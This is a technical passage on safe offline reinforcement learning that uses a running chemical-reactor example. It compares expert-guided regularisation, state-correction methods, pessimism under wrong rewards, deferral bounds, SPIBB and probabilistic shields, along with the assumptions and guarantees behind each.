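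With an expert, the simplest remedy is to make the policy imitate one source at a time, for example the log when u is below 0.5 and the expert otherwise. The truck would then pass on one side or the other. However, the action jumps at the threshold, so a small error in the gate there changes it completely.

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, argue against all-or-nothing decisions on other grounds. They study online learning with a few demonstrations. An older rule, the Q-filter, imitates a demonstrated action only when the critic values it above the policy's own. They instead weight imitation by the probability that the demonstrated action is better, given the disagreement among several critics. In the coolant example, the five critics put the fully open valve at 5 ± 0.14 and the half-open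 valve at 7 ± 5.3. If the expert demonstrates the fully open valve and the policy proposes the half-open one, the Q-filter gives imitation no weight, while the smooth rule gives it a weight of about 0.35. According to their analysis, smooth weights make the training updates less noisy. In a simulated block-stacking task, their method succeeded 92% of the time, against 6.4% for an existing method. But an intermediate weight can hold a policy midway between two actions, so an all-or-nothing rule is the better choice for the truck.

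### Expert actions that the log lacks

If no operator ever cut the feed to 0.2 in the rare state, the critic has no data on what follows. It may still need an estimate, because the training targets in TD3 and related algorithms depend on the policy's next action. Once the policy imitates the expert, that action is not in the critic's training data.

Suppose the true return after the expert's cut is 4 and the critic estimates 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the preceding minute contains 8.1 instead of 3.6. Training therefore overvalues approaching the dangerous state, so the policy will go there more often and depend on the expert's action to get out. If the critic estimates −5 instead, the policy will avoid a state from which recovery is easy, and the plant will lose production. The expert may be entirely right about safety in both cases, but its recommendation contains no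 information about reward.

CQL makes the second error more likely because it lowers the value estimates of unsupported actions, including the expert's. Training against the critic then moves the policy away from the expert in the states where the designers brought in the expert.

There are a few ways around this, but each has a drawback. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates values only from logged actions. Its critic doesn't have to extrapolate to the expert's action, but its values then describe a plant in which nobody follows the expert. Engineers with a simulator could run the expert's action there and add the resulting rewards to the log. Baseline bootstrapping, which is backed by proofs, falls back on the policy that produced the log, whose actions are the most likely to appear in it, but this excludes an expert who would do something new.

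### States that never enter a training batch

During training, nothing pulls the policy toward either the expert or the logged data at 110 °C, a temperature missing from the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* describes three ways an agent can reach an unlogged state. The policy may take an unlogged action, the environment may be random enough to produce a new state (including a new starting state), or an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind, may push the agent there.

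If the policy learned in training to cut the feed further as the temperature rose from 85 °C to 92 °C, it may continue the trend at 110 °C. It may also do something quite different, and the training loss doesn't indicate which.

Researchers usually make synthetic states for training by adding random noise to logged ones, which keeps most of them close to the logged data. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 °C, a logged state at 92 °C becomes one at 96 °C or above about 2% of the time, and 110 °C is nine standard deviations away. Larger noise produces states further from the data, but it also produces combinations of readings that could not occur in any reactor, such as a high temperature with the pressure of a cold vessel.

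The designers also have to specify what the policy should do in each synthetic state. Without an expert to query, they need another way to do this.

### Letting the constraint vary

So far the data term has had a fixed weight or one set by a gate. *Hundreds Guide Millions*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, introduces GORL, which learns the weight from a few expert demonstrations. A small guiding network sets the weight for each logged sample. The weight should constrain the policy strongly on samples that resemble expert behaviour and weakly on samples that look random.

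In each training step, the program first makes a trial update to the policy on a batch from the log, using the current sample weights. It then measures how far the trial policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrations, and adjusts the guiding network to reduce that distance. Finally, it discards the trial update and redoes it with the new weights. Yang and colleagues show that this raises the weight of samples whose imitation would move the policy in the same direction as imitating the expert.

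Suppose a policy sets the feed valve to 0.5 in every state, while the expert's setting is 0.2. Imitating a logged action of 0.3 would move the policy towards the expert, so that sample pushes the guiding network to give it more weight, while a logged 0.8 pushes the network to give it less. However, the guiding network's only input is the imitation loss. Logged actions of 0.3 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.5, so they must get the same weight, even though only imitating 0.3 would move the policy towards the expert. The network also has no information about whether the state is rare or dangerous.

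Lowering the weight on the log gives more influence to the critic, not to the expert. The policy learns from the log and the critic, and the expert's demonstrations affect it only through the weights. In the earlier example, if the only logged action in a state is 0.8 and its weight is B, the policy chooses 0.8 + 0.1/B. Lowering B from 1 to 0.5 raises the chosen action from 0.9 to 1.0, which opens the feed valve further.

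Yang and colleagues tested GORL on tasks from D4RL, a widely used set of offline benchmarks on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. For each task, they used 200 expert samples alongside a log of roughly 100,000 or a million samples. Adding GORL to TD3+BC raised its total score over 12 simulated walking datasets from 699.5 to 756.5. GORL also raised the totals of the three other algorithms they tried, and it added only about 2% to the training time. Simply mixing the 200 samples into the log usually lowered the scores. Mixing worked better than guidance only when they had about 100,000 expert samples.

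The study also compared GORL with seven fixed weights. The best single weight reached a total of 704.3, well below GORL's 756.5. But picking the best of the seven separately for each dataset gives a total of 812.5, according to the study's table. So GORL does not find the best possible balance, but it avoids the trial runs that this tuning requires, which a hospital or a chemical plant would value. The study reports only returns, so it does not show whether the resulting policy is safer.

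Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's method, TD3-BST, adjusts the constraint without any expert. If C is its network's uncertainty about the policy's proposed action, from 0 to 1, the imitation term gets the weight

exp(C/μ) − 1

where μ controls how fast the weight grows. With μ = 1, the weight is 0 for an action that fits the log perfectly, 0.65 when C is 0.5 and 1.72 when C is 1. The policy can therefore choose freely among familiar actions and meets resistance as it leaves them. The gain was largest in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. In the two versions of the largest maze, TD3+BC scored 0.2 and 0.0, and TD3-BST scored 79.7 and 76.1.

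This conflicts directly with guidance from a safety expert. High uncertainty strengthens the pull towards the log in TD3-BST, but towards the expert in a gate. If engineers combined the two and the expert proposed an unlogged feed setting of 0.2, the uncertainty network would score that action as unfamiliar and pull the policy back towards 0.8. A consistent design would separate unfamiliar states from unfamiliar actions. The state's unfamiliarity would determine whether the policy is pulled towards the log or the expert, and the action's unfamiliarity would matter only when the pull is towards the log.

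### Returning to familiar states without an expert

SCAS, the method in *OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, gives synthetic states a lesson that needs no expert. It takes a logged transition from s to s′, adds noise to s to get a disturbed state ŝ, and trains the policy to reach s′ from there anyway. A learned model M predicts the next state. The policy pays the penalty

exp(α[V(s′) − V(s)]) · ‖M(ŝ,π(ŝ)) − s′‖²

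where V is the critic's value of a state and α is a constant. Suppose the log contains a minute at 92 °C followed by one at 88 °C, and the noise turns 92 into 94. If the model predicts that a fully open coolant valve leads from 94 °C to 89 °C and a half-open one to 95 °C, the squared errors are 1 and 49, and the policy learns to open the valve fully.

The exponential gives more weight to transitions that raise the estimated return. With α = 1, a transition gets a weight of 7.4 if the new state's estimated return is 2 higher than the last state's, and 0.14 if it is 2 lower. The policy therefore learns to return to the parts of the log with higher estimated returns, which in a reactor could be hot, productive states close to the limit.

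On the same 12 walking datasets that Yang and colleagues used, SCAS scored a total of 810.1 with one set of hyperparameters. When the researchers added random noise to the policy's actions for up to 40 steps per run, SCAS scored higher than TD3+BC, CQL and an earlier state-correction method. It also did well on most tasks when they removed the usual term that maximises Q, so that the critic influenced training only through the exponential weights. Those tasks apparently required mostly that the policy return to good parts of the logged data.

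Jiang, Jiang and Tan, in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, think it unnecessarily strict to aim for a particular next state. Their method, DASP, rewards the policy for reaching any state in a densely populated part of the log. From a disturbed state ŝ, the policy maximises the expected value of

log d(ŝ′)

where d is the density of the logged states and ŝ′ is the state that follows. One compact network predicts the next state and estimates its density. A threshold caps the reward, so the policy has no reason to crowd into the most common state of all. In the reactor, DASP would accept any route from 94 °C back to ordinary temperatures.

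Jiang and colleagues report that DASP averaged 89.0 over 15 walking datasets, compared with 76.3 for SCAS. In AntMaze the two methods were level, at 68.6 and 68.5. Putting too much weight on the density term, which favors familiar states, lowers return. On one of the two-legged walker's datasets, DASP scored 108.6 at the best weight and 85.6 at a very large one.

The researchers also pushed the simulated robots with outside forces. Under the largest force, DASP's scores in the paper's tables were 22%, 18% and 18% lower than its undisturbed scores for the three robots. The paper reports somewhat smaller falls, which don't match those scores. The scores of OSR-10, an earlier state-correction method, fell by 24%, 10% and 13%. DASP started from higher scores but was not clearly better at recovering.

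Nine of the walking datasets appear in all four papers, so their totals can be set side by side.

| Method | Source of the extra guidance | Total over nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | none | 677.4 |
| TD3+BC with GORL | 200 expert samples per task | 720.9 |
| SCAS | learned model and critic | 764.9 |
| TD3-BST | uncertainty network | 820.7 |
| DASP | learned model and density | 909.4 |

The figures come from separate experiments with different amounts of tuning, and Jiang and colleagues chose DASP's weight for each robot by its score. Still, three methods without an expert outscored the one that used expert samples. Anyone who proposes a safety expert for such tasks should compare it with these methods as well as with TD3+BC.

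Jiang and colleagues call an action safe if it leads to states that are well represented in the logged data. They checked their measure by comparing a trained policy's actions with random ones, which provides little evidence about accidents. Density, like a count of states, is a good proxy for safety only if the people who produced the data were careful.

### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

If the log records careful behavior, it may be enough to produce a safe policy on its own. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on datasets whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On several datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the resulting policies travelled further and stayed upright longer than the policy that had collected the data, although none of the wrong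 rewards encouraged staying upright. Some did better than policies trained on the true reward.

A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about whatever the data don't cover. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The worst possible return is then −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and the learner assigns that value to everything outside the log. If every reward in the reactor's log is set to zero, a policy that leaves the logged states after one minute has an estimated return of −9, one that leaves after ten minutes has −3.5, and one that never leaves has 0. The learner will therefore stay within the logged states for as long as possible.

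If the plant's computer stops recording whenever the reactor overheats, the states just before the recording stops lead to states that are missing from the log. The policy will avoid those earlier states, even without a cost signal. Plain imitation doesn't account for what happens after an action, so it copies a logged action even if the recording ended a minute later.

Li and colleagues express this as a constrained problem. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the return under whatever reward it receives, right or wrong, subject to never leaving the data's support. The learned policy behaves well only if the data have a "positive bias", meaning that the policies which solve this problem also do well under the true reward. They prove that, in that case, the learned policy's shortfall in true return and its chance of leaving the support are both small, and shrink with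 more data and more pessimism. So if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data, the learned policy will with high probability visit only safe states.

Both conditions can fail. Every episode of HalfCheetah, a running robot, lasts 1,000 steps, so episode length carries no information, and policies trained there on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Such policies also fell behind on the more varied datasets for Hopper and the two-legged walker, because a policy can stay inside a varied log in many ways, not all of them good. More diverse data can therefore make a policy depend more on a correct reward. Reliability also depended on the algorithm. Two methods with proven pessimism were the most reliable, while CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the walker's datasets.

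Li and colleagues removed the final transitions, in which the robot falls, from the Hopper and walker data before training on wrong rewards. This left falling outside the data, so pessimism led the trained policies to avoid it. They tested the same idea more directly on Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that records cost separately from reward. They deleted every transition with a cost above zero and ran two ordinary offline algorithms on what remained. The results were comparable with those of the best specialised safe method for each task, and costs were generally low, except in tasks that involve moving in a circle. They describe these results as preliminary. Somebody still had to decide which transitions were unsafe, so the knowledge an expert would have supplied during training was used to filter the data beforehand.

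### Separating the expert from the log

If a guided policy overheats the reactor less often than an unguided one, the expert's advice may be the reason. Another possible reason is that the log came from careful operators and the guidance only made the policy stay closer to the log. Using the same log and the same offline method for both policies does not rule this out. In the feed-valve example, adding the expert's term nearly doubled the total weight of the penalties and halved the critic's influence, regardless of what the expert recommended.

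A control experiment could separate the two explanations. It would train three policies on the same log:

- an unguided policy
- a placebo policy, whose extra term has the same gate and weight as the expert's but points to the logged action
- a policy guided by the expert

In the feed-valve example, the placebo policy would maximise λQ − 1.9(a − 0.8)² and choose about 0.85. It is as strongly constrained as the guided policy but has learned nothing from the expert. The researchers would train all three policies with the true reward, then again with zero, random and negated rewards. They would count overheated minutes separately from return.

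If, under the true reward, the unguided policy lets the plant overheat for 12 minutes in every thousand, and the policy with the stronger constraint and the expert-guided policy each do so for 5, then the stronger constraint explains the gain and the plant doesn't need the expert. Counts of 12, 11 and 4, in the same order, would favour the expert. If the unguided policy's count falls from 12 to 4 when it is trained with all rewards set to zero, the log was enough to keep it safe, and training on the true reward made it less safe. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check for offline benchmarks. Neither the abstracts by Verma and colleagues nor the ExID experiments described above include this check.

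The researchers should also start some test runs in states outside the log. The survival result applies to policies that begin in familiar states and can remain there. A pump failure that heats the reactor to 110 °C breaks that condition, and pessimism provides no way to return to familiar states. An expert that knows how to cool an overheated reactor could help substantially in this case, if its guidance reached the policy through synthetic states or if the expert could take over at run time.

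## What can be proved about deferring and blocking actions

An exact formula gives the effect on return of letting an expert take over a reactor at run time, for any kind of policy and expert. But the formula contains quantities that engineers often cannot get from a log. Methods with a guarantee therefore add assumptions about the log, the fallback or the plant.

### The price of deferral

Let π be the learned policy, π_e the expert and g(s) the gate, which here is the probability that the expert acts in state s. The expert's advantage over the learned policy is

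A(s,π_e) = Q_π(s,π_e(s)) − V_π(s)

V_π(s) is the true return from following the learned policy from s onwards. Q_π(s,π_e(s)) is the true return from taking the expert's action once and then following the learned policy. The advantage therefore measures the effect of a single deferral.

Now consider a run in which the gate decides who acts at each step. The advantage of whichever action the plant receives is, on average, r + γV_π(s′) − V_π(s), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Multiply the advantage at time t by γᵗ and add up the whole run. The value of each next state enters with a plus sign at one step and with a minus sign, equally discounted, at the following step, so these terms cancel. What remains is the discounted sum of rewards minus V_π(s₀), the return of the learned policy from the starting state. The learned policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero over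 itself, so only the deferrals contribute:

V_gated(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · average of g(s)·A(s,π_e)

The average is over the states that the gated policy visits, with later states weighted less because of the discount. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the discount weights, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. If the expert acts in 5% of the visited states and its average advantage there is −0.2, return changes by 100 × 0.05 × (−0.2) = −1.0. For a plant that earns one unit of reward a minute, and so has a return of 100, deferral lowers return by 1%.

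This is a case of the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) restates the lemma with the same kind of proof. The shortfall formula in the ExID proof is another case, with the best possible policy as the reference.

The average must be taken over the states that the gated policy visits. Suppose the learned policy cools badly and spends 20% of its time in hot states, but the expert's cooling brings this down to 5%. If engineers estimated the deferral rate from runs without the expert, they would predict a loss of 4.0 instead of 1.0. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) bounds how far the visited states can shift when a teacher sometimes overrides a student. The bound depends on how much the two policies differ and on the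 share of that difference that falls in states where the teacher has control. An override that repeats what the student would have done adds nothing to the bound. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated lane changing, derives similar bounds on how far a teacher's interventions can move the return. The 75% reduction in crashes that it reports is an experimental result, because the bounds cover only return.

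A gate that checks deferrals one at a time can also reject a good expert. The first minute of an emergency cooling routine may have a negative advantage, because production falls and the learned policy then half-closes the valve again. Later minutes may have large positive advantages, but the plant never reaches them if the gate allows only actions that have a positive advantage on their own.

The greatest difficulty offline is that the formula uses true returns. In the earlier example at 92 °C, the critic overestimates the return from the half-open valve, so engineers who trusted it would record the expert's advantage as −2 when it is really +5. The critic is least reliable in the rare states where the gate defers most.

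### When deferral improves safety and return together

The derivation works for any signal that adds up over time. Replacing reward with cost gives

change in cost = 1/(1 − γ) · average of g(s)·A_c(s,π_e)

where A_c is the expert's advantage in cost, so a negative value means fewer unsafe events. If it averages −0.4 over the 5% of states where the expert acts, the discounted number of overheated minutes falls by 2.0. At a price of 1.0 in return, each overheated minute avoided costs half a unit.

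The signs of the two averages give four cases:

| Advantage in return | Advantage in cost | Effect of deferring | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | both improve | The policy half-opens the coolant valve at 92 °C because of a critic error, and the expert opens it fully |
| negative | negative | safer, but less return | The policy runs hot with few accidents, and the expert cools |
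| positive | positive | more return, but less safe | The "expert" was tuned for output |
| negative | positive | both get worse | The expert overcools a normal reactor, and unreacted feed builds up and later overheats it |

Deferring to the expert is most likely to improve both return and safety where the learned policy is wrong. This is the best argument for a gate based on uncertainty, since the policy is more often wrong where it had little data. Where the policy is competent, deferring to a cautious expert usually lowers return, and deferring to a careless one can worsen both return and safety.

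Some deferrals can also be harmful even when the average is good. Suppose the advantage in cost is −0.6 in 4% of the visited states and +0.4 in another 1%. The total change is 100 × (−0.024 + 0.004) = −2.0, the same as before, although the expert adds risk in a fifth of the states where it acts. Closing the gate in those states would reduce cost by roughly another 0.4, depending on how the change altered the states visited.

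### Comparing the policy with its backup

Nothing requires the learned policy to be the reference. If the expert is the reference, the formula becomes

cost of gated policy − cost of expert = 1/(1 − γ) · average of (1 − g(s))·A_c,e(s,π)

where A_c,e(s,π) is the extra cost of letting the learned policy act once before the expert resumes control. Now only the states where the learned policy acts contribute. If it never acts when its action is riskier than the expert's, the gated policy is at least as safe as the expert.

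Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, turned this argument into an online method called SAILR. They define risk as the probability of ever entering an irreversible unsafe state, such as a robot having fallen over. A backup policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of the proposed action exceeds that of the backup's action by more than a margin η. The advantage over a fixed limit on risk is that this rule lets the learner try something else in states where the backup is certain to fail, since no action can be riskier there.

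Small allowances add up over a run. Wagener and colleagues prove that the risk of the protected policy exceeds the estimated risk of the backup by at most (σ + η)/(1 − γ), where η is the margin and σ measures how much the risk estimates understate the danger from one step to the next. With γ = 0.99 and perfect estimates, a margin of 0.0005 can add 0.05 to the probability of failure. If the estimates may be wrong by 0.01, σ can reach 1.99 × 0.01, and the bound allows an extra risk of 1.99, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping the bound on extra risk below 0.05, even with η at zero, would require estimates accurate to about 0.00025 for every state and action, which thirty-six logged minutes at 92 °C can't provide.

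The safety guarantee has a price here too. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return of the trained policy is within

2P/(1 − γ) + ε

of any policy chosen for comparison. P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy would ever trigger an override, and ε is the error left over from training. A P of 5% allows a loss of 10 out of a maximum return of 100. This is much more pessimistic than the exact formula because it allows for losing nearly all the reward after the first override.

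During training, SAILR treats an override as the end of the episode and adds a penalty of −1. The policy therefore learns to avoid overrides, and engineers can eventually run it without the backup.

### Falling back on the policy that produced the log

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes SPIBB, an offline method that avoids estimating risk for unfamiliar actions. SPIBB starts from a known baseline policy that also collected the data, and counts how often each state-action pair occurs. If a pair's count is below a chosen threshold, the action keeps the probability that the baseline gave it. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated return among those whose counts meet the threshold.

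Suppose the reactor's log contains 1,000 minutes at 85 °C, and the threshold is 50:

| Coolant valve | Logged minutes | Estimated return | Baseline probability | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | 600 | 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-quarters open | 330 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Half-open | 40 | 9 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A quarter open | 30 | −5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

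An ordinary offline learner would always choose the half-open valve, based on 40 minutes of data. SPIBB leaves the half-open setting's probability at 4% and moves the fully open valve's 60% to the three-quarters setting. It also keeps the quarter-open setting at 3%, even though that setting looks terrible, because 30 minutes of data are too few to rule out an action or recommend it. The relaxed version may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. Laroche and colleagues found this version safer in most of their tests, although the proof no longer covers it.

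The log contains 36 minutes at 92 °C, and every action's count there is below the threshold, so SPIBB reproduces the baseline completely. SPIBB counts state-action pairs, not only states, so it also restricts rare actions in common states.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return falls short of the baseline's by no more than

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √[(2/N)·log(2·n·m·2ⁿ/δ)] − (estimated improvement)

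N is the threshold, n the number of states, m the number of actions and V_max the largest possible size of the return. The estimated improvement is the gain over the baseline in a model built from the log. Raising the threshold shrinks the first term, but it also leaves fewer pairs the method may change, so the improvement tends to shrink too.

The formula is very loose. One of the paper's test environments is a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, though no return in this task can exceed 1. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 33 million visits to each pair that the method can change. The required number of visits also grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, because of the 2ⁿ inside the logarithm.

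SPIBB did much better in practice than its bound guarantees. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for the grid and averaged the scores of the worst 1% of runs. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. An unconstrained learner often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from large datasets, because the data can contain only one or two examples of an action the baseline rarely takes. SPIBB with a threshold of 20 stayed safe and came close to the optimum on large datasets. In randomly generated environments with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst runs. With a poor baseline, the unconstrained learner did better on small datasets, and SPIBB was too cautious.

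In this literature, a policy is "safe" if its return is no lower than the baseline's. If the baseline is the behavior of operators who overheat the reactor once a week, a policy that does the same counts as safe.

### Why the fallback must match the log

SPIBB can give a guarantee even for actions with almost no data because its proof groups steps together. If the operators choose a well-counted action one minute and only rare ones for the next three, the proof treats all four minutes as one long action that begins with the well-counted choice. The log contains at least N examples of such long actions for each starting pair. These examples record where the plant ends up and the reward along the way, so there is no need to estimate the effect of each rare step separately.

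This works only if the fallback acts as the operators did in the rare steps, and Laroche and colleagues state in a footnote that the data must come from the baseline. Deferral and the behaviour constraint agree in SPIBB because both lead to the behaviour policy. With a separate safety expert, they no longer agree. In the earlier feed valve example, the operators left the valve at 0.8 in a rare hot state, and the expert would cut it to 0.2. The log records what followed a setting of 0.8 but contains no long action that passes through 0.2, so more minutes of the same log would not help.

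Laroche and colleagues tested a mismatch by collecting the grid data with random moves while keeping the original baseline as the fallback. SPIBB still clearly outperformed its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 recorded runs. This is encouraging for separate experts, although the test was favorable because random moves cover every action, including those of the fallback, and a careful operator's log does not.

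Engineers may also not know the behaviour policy, for example if the log combines shifts by different operators. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves bounds for a baseline estimated from the same log when the number of states is finite. The estimated probability of an action in a state is the share of visits to that state in which the action was taken. This is undefined for a state that never occurs in the log, and one later implementation gives every action equal probability there. At 110 °C, it would therefore choose a valve setting at random. A hand-built controller would be better in that state, though SPIBB's proof does not cover it.

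### Computing a shield from the log

Shields address the weakness in SPIBB's definition of safety by directly limiting the chance of an unsafe event. Most shields require a correct model of the plant. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) estimates a model from the log and allows for errors in the estimate.

The engineers have to specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible at all. For the reactor, the unsafe states might be those above the temperature limit and the target any temperature below 80 °C. For each possible transition, the program estimates a probability from the log and places an interval around it with half-width

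√[log(2/δ_T) / (2N)]

where N is the number of times the state-action pair occurs and δ_T is the chance of error allowed for that transition. The program then calculates, for every state and action, the probability of reaching a target before any unsafe state. It assumes the worst transition probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible actions afterwards. The shield removes every action whose worst-case probability of failure is θ or more.

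Suppose the reactor model has 1,000 possible transitions and the total chance of error is 0.1, so that δ_T is 0.0001. In all 36 logged minutes at 92 °C, the fully open valve brought the temperature down. If the estimate is the plain frequency, the estimated chance of overheating is zero, but the interval's half-width is 0.37, so the worst case is 37%. With θ = 0.2, the shield removes this action, although it is the only one with a perfect record. The action would need 124 such minutes to pass. Untried settings that could lead straight to overheating have even higher worst cases, since their intervals run from almost 0 to 1.

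The theorem assumes that at least one valve setting passes in every state, but none passes at 92 °C. In practice, the program keeps the action that comes closest to passing, along with any others within a small margin of it. Here that would leave the valve fully open, which is correct, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply. This is likely to happen in the states that matter most when the log comes from careful operators.

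Where the assumption holds, Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each remaining action has a true failure probability of at most θ, provided that the plant takes the safest actions from then on. But the learned policy may instead take another slightly risky action. For example, suppose a production setting has a 5% chance of overheating each minute, and a completely safe setting is also available. The production setting passes a shield with θ = 0.2 every time, but a policy that used it for 20 minutes would overheat with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores past risk. Its limit applies from each state onwards and does not cap the risk of a whole run.

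They then combine the shield with SPIBB. This method gives removed actions a probability of zero and splits their baseline probability equally among the remaining actions, so removing one rare action makes another rare action slightly more likely. If the shield removed the quarter-open setting at 85 °C, the baseline probabilities of the other three would rise to 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05. SPIBB would keep 0.05 for the half-open setting and give 0.95 to the three-quarters setting.

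According to Galesloot and colleagues, SPIBB's guarantee of improvement still holds relative to the shielded baseline. This step needs more argument, because the SPIBB proof requires the fallback to match the data, which came from the unshielded baseline. Their lemmas show that the combined method finds the best allowed policy for the estimated model and that this policy uses only actions that pass the shield.

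The experiments used four simulated tasks, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 10% chance of error for the model. Random environments had 50 states, including five traps. Wet Chicken, in which a boat tries to stay near the edge of a waterfall, had 26 states, and Frozen Lake, a grid with holes, had 64. A simplified Pacman maze with two ghosts had 117,649 states. The shield allowed a failure probability of 0.2 in the first three tasks and 0.01 in Pacman. The count threshold for SPIBB was 7 in Wet Chicken and 3 elsewhere, which is far too low for the improvement bound to be meaningful.

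Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and compared the averages and the ten worst runs. The shielded methods did better on small datasets, and the difference mostly disappeared on large ones. The clearest gain was in Pacman, where the average of the ten worst shielded runs beat the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, shielded policies trained on small datasets avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. More data sometimes made the shielded baseline worse, because as the intervals narrowed, more actions passed the fixed limit, including some poor ones.

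Like the ExID experiments, these measured return and did not count failures. Unsafe states carried a penalty, so a negative average return proves that a policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive average may still reach them.

### Limiting the risk of a whole run

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, June 2026) presents a shield that does take past risk into account. It works on a robust Markov decision process, a model in which each transition has a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. The interval model built from the reactor's log is an example.

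The shield starts with a budget p, the largest acceptable probability of breaking the safety rule during the run. Whenever the policy chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to each state that could come next. The average of the new budgets under the worst transition probabilities in the model may not exceed the current budget. The budget must be 1 in a state where the rule has already been broken and at least β(s) in any other state s, where β(s) is an upper bound on the risk that remains even with the safest actions.

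With p = 0.2, the risky production setting from the previous example uses up 0.05 of the budget in its first minute. After that minute passes without overheating, the budget is (0.2 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.158. Three more such minutes reduce it to 0.114, 0.067 and 0.018. A fifth risky minute would need 0.05, so the policy must switch to the safe setting or choose the risky one with a probability of at most about 36%. Four risky minutes have a total failure probability of 18.5%, and five would have 22.6%. The shield based on individual states would have allowed all 20 risky minutes.

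Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning every policy that obeys it keeps the risk of the whole run at or below p for all transition probabilities in the model. The proof requires a finite set of states, or a finite simplification that keeps everything relevant to safety, and a starting state where β is no higher than p. If the model comes from samples, the result holds with the same confidence as the model.

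They also prove that the shield is optimal, meaning that for every safe policy in the model, some policy that obeys the shield earns almost the same return. If β is exact, no return is lost. Otherwise, the possible loss depends on the error in β and on the gap between p and β in the starting state. For example, if the error is 0.01, p is 0.1, β at the start is 0.05, rewards are between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows a loss of up to 33, while the maximum possible return is 100. The proof also requires the starting β to be strictly below p and each simplified history of the plant to correspond to only one real history. A simplification that merged two reactors with different amounts of catalyst would violate the second condition.

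For offline learning, the main obstacle is where the samples come from. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state-action pair from a simulator. For the reactor, that would include opening the valve a quarter of the way at 92 °C, which no careful operator does. They then trained the policy online in the simulator with the shield active. In their slippery version of Pacman, they could not build a shield from the smallest samples because the uncertainty was too great.

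With enough samples, their shields met the required safety level in all three kinds of environment they tested, and returns rose with sample size. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more but frequently failed to meet the requirement on small and medium samples. The experiments are good evidence for using intervals but weaker evidence for the safety level itself, because each of the three trained policies was checked on only 15 runs. Even 45 runs without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 6%, so the proof supports the safety level more strongly than the experiments do.

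### What a count-based gate lacks

The methods rest on different assumptions. The last column below covers a neural policy combined with a gate that counts states and hands rare ones to a separate expert, as in the work of Verma and colleagues.

| Assumption | SPIBB | Shield from a log | Shield with a risk budget | Count-based gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite states | required | required | required, at least for safety | usually absent |
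| Known safety labels | not used | unsafe and target states | a formal safety rule | not used |
| Safe fallback | the baseline | not required, since the shield corrects the baseline | not required | the expert, assumed safe |
| Data that cover the fallback | yes, the baseline collected them | partly | yes, from a simulator | no |
| Enough data | for every pair the method changes | for at least one action in every state | for every state and action | absent where the expert acts |

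Continuous sensor readings violate the first assumption. Counting within temperature bands doesn't fix this, because a neural policy may act differently at the two ends of a band, and training on one band can change its actions in another. Laroche and colleagues tried weighting the count by distance in a simulated helicopter task. Each logged example of the same action adds 1 minus its distance from the current state, or 0 if the distance is more than 1. Two examples at distances of 0.2 and 0.7 count as 1.1. With 10,000 to 30,000 logged transitions, a standard neural learner did much worse than the baseline. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average with a threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of 8 or more. The theorems don't extend to this version, and it depends on a distance measure chosen to suit the helicopter task.

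Safety labels are easy to supply for a reactor with a temperature limit and harder to supply for a hospital, where nearly every state of a very sick patient carries some risk. A count-based gate needs no labels, but it measures rarity rather than danger.

Both the gate and SPIBB assume a safe fallback. The log contains data on SPIBB's baseline but not on a separate expert. Raising the gate's threshold can't make up for missing data, because it lets the expert act in more states without adding information about what the expert's actions do there.

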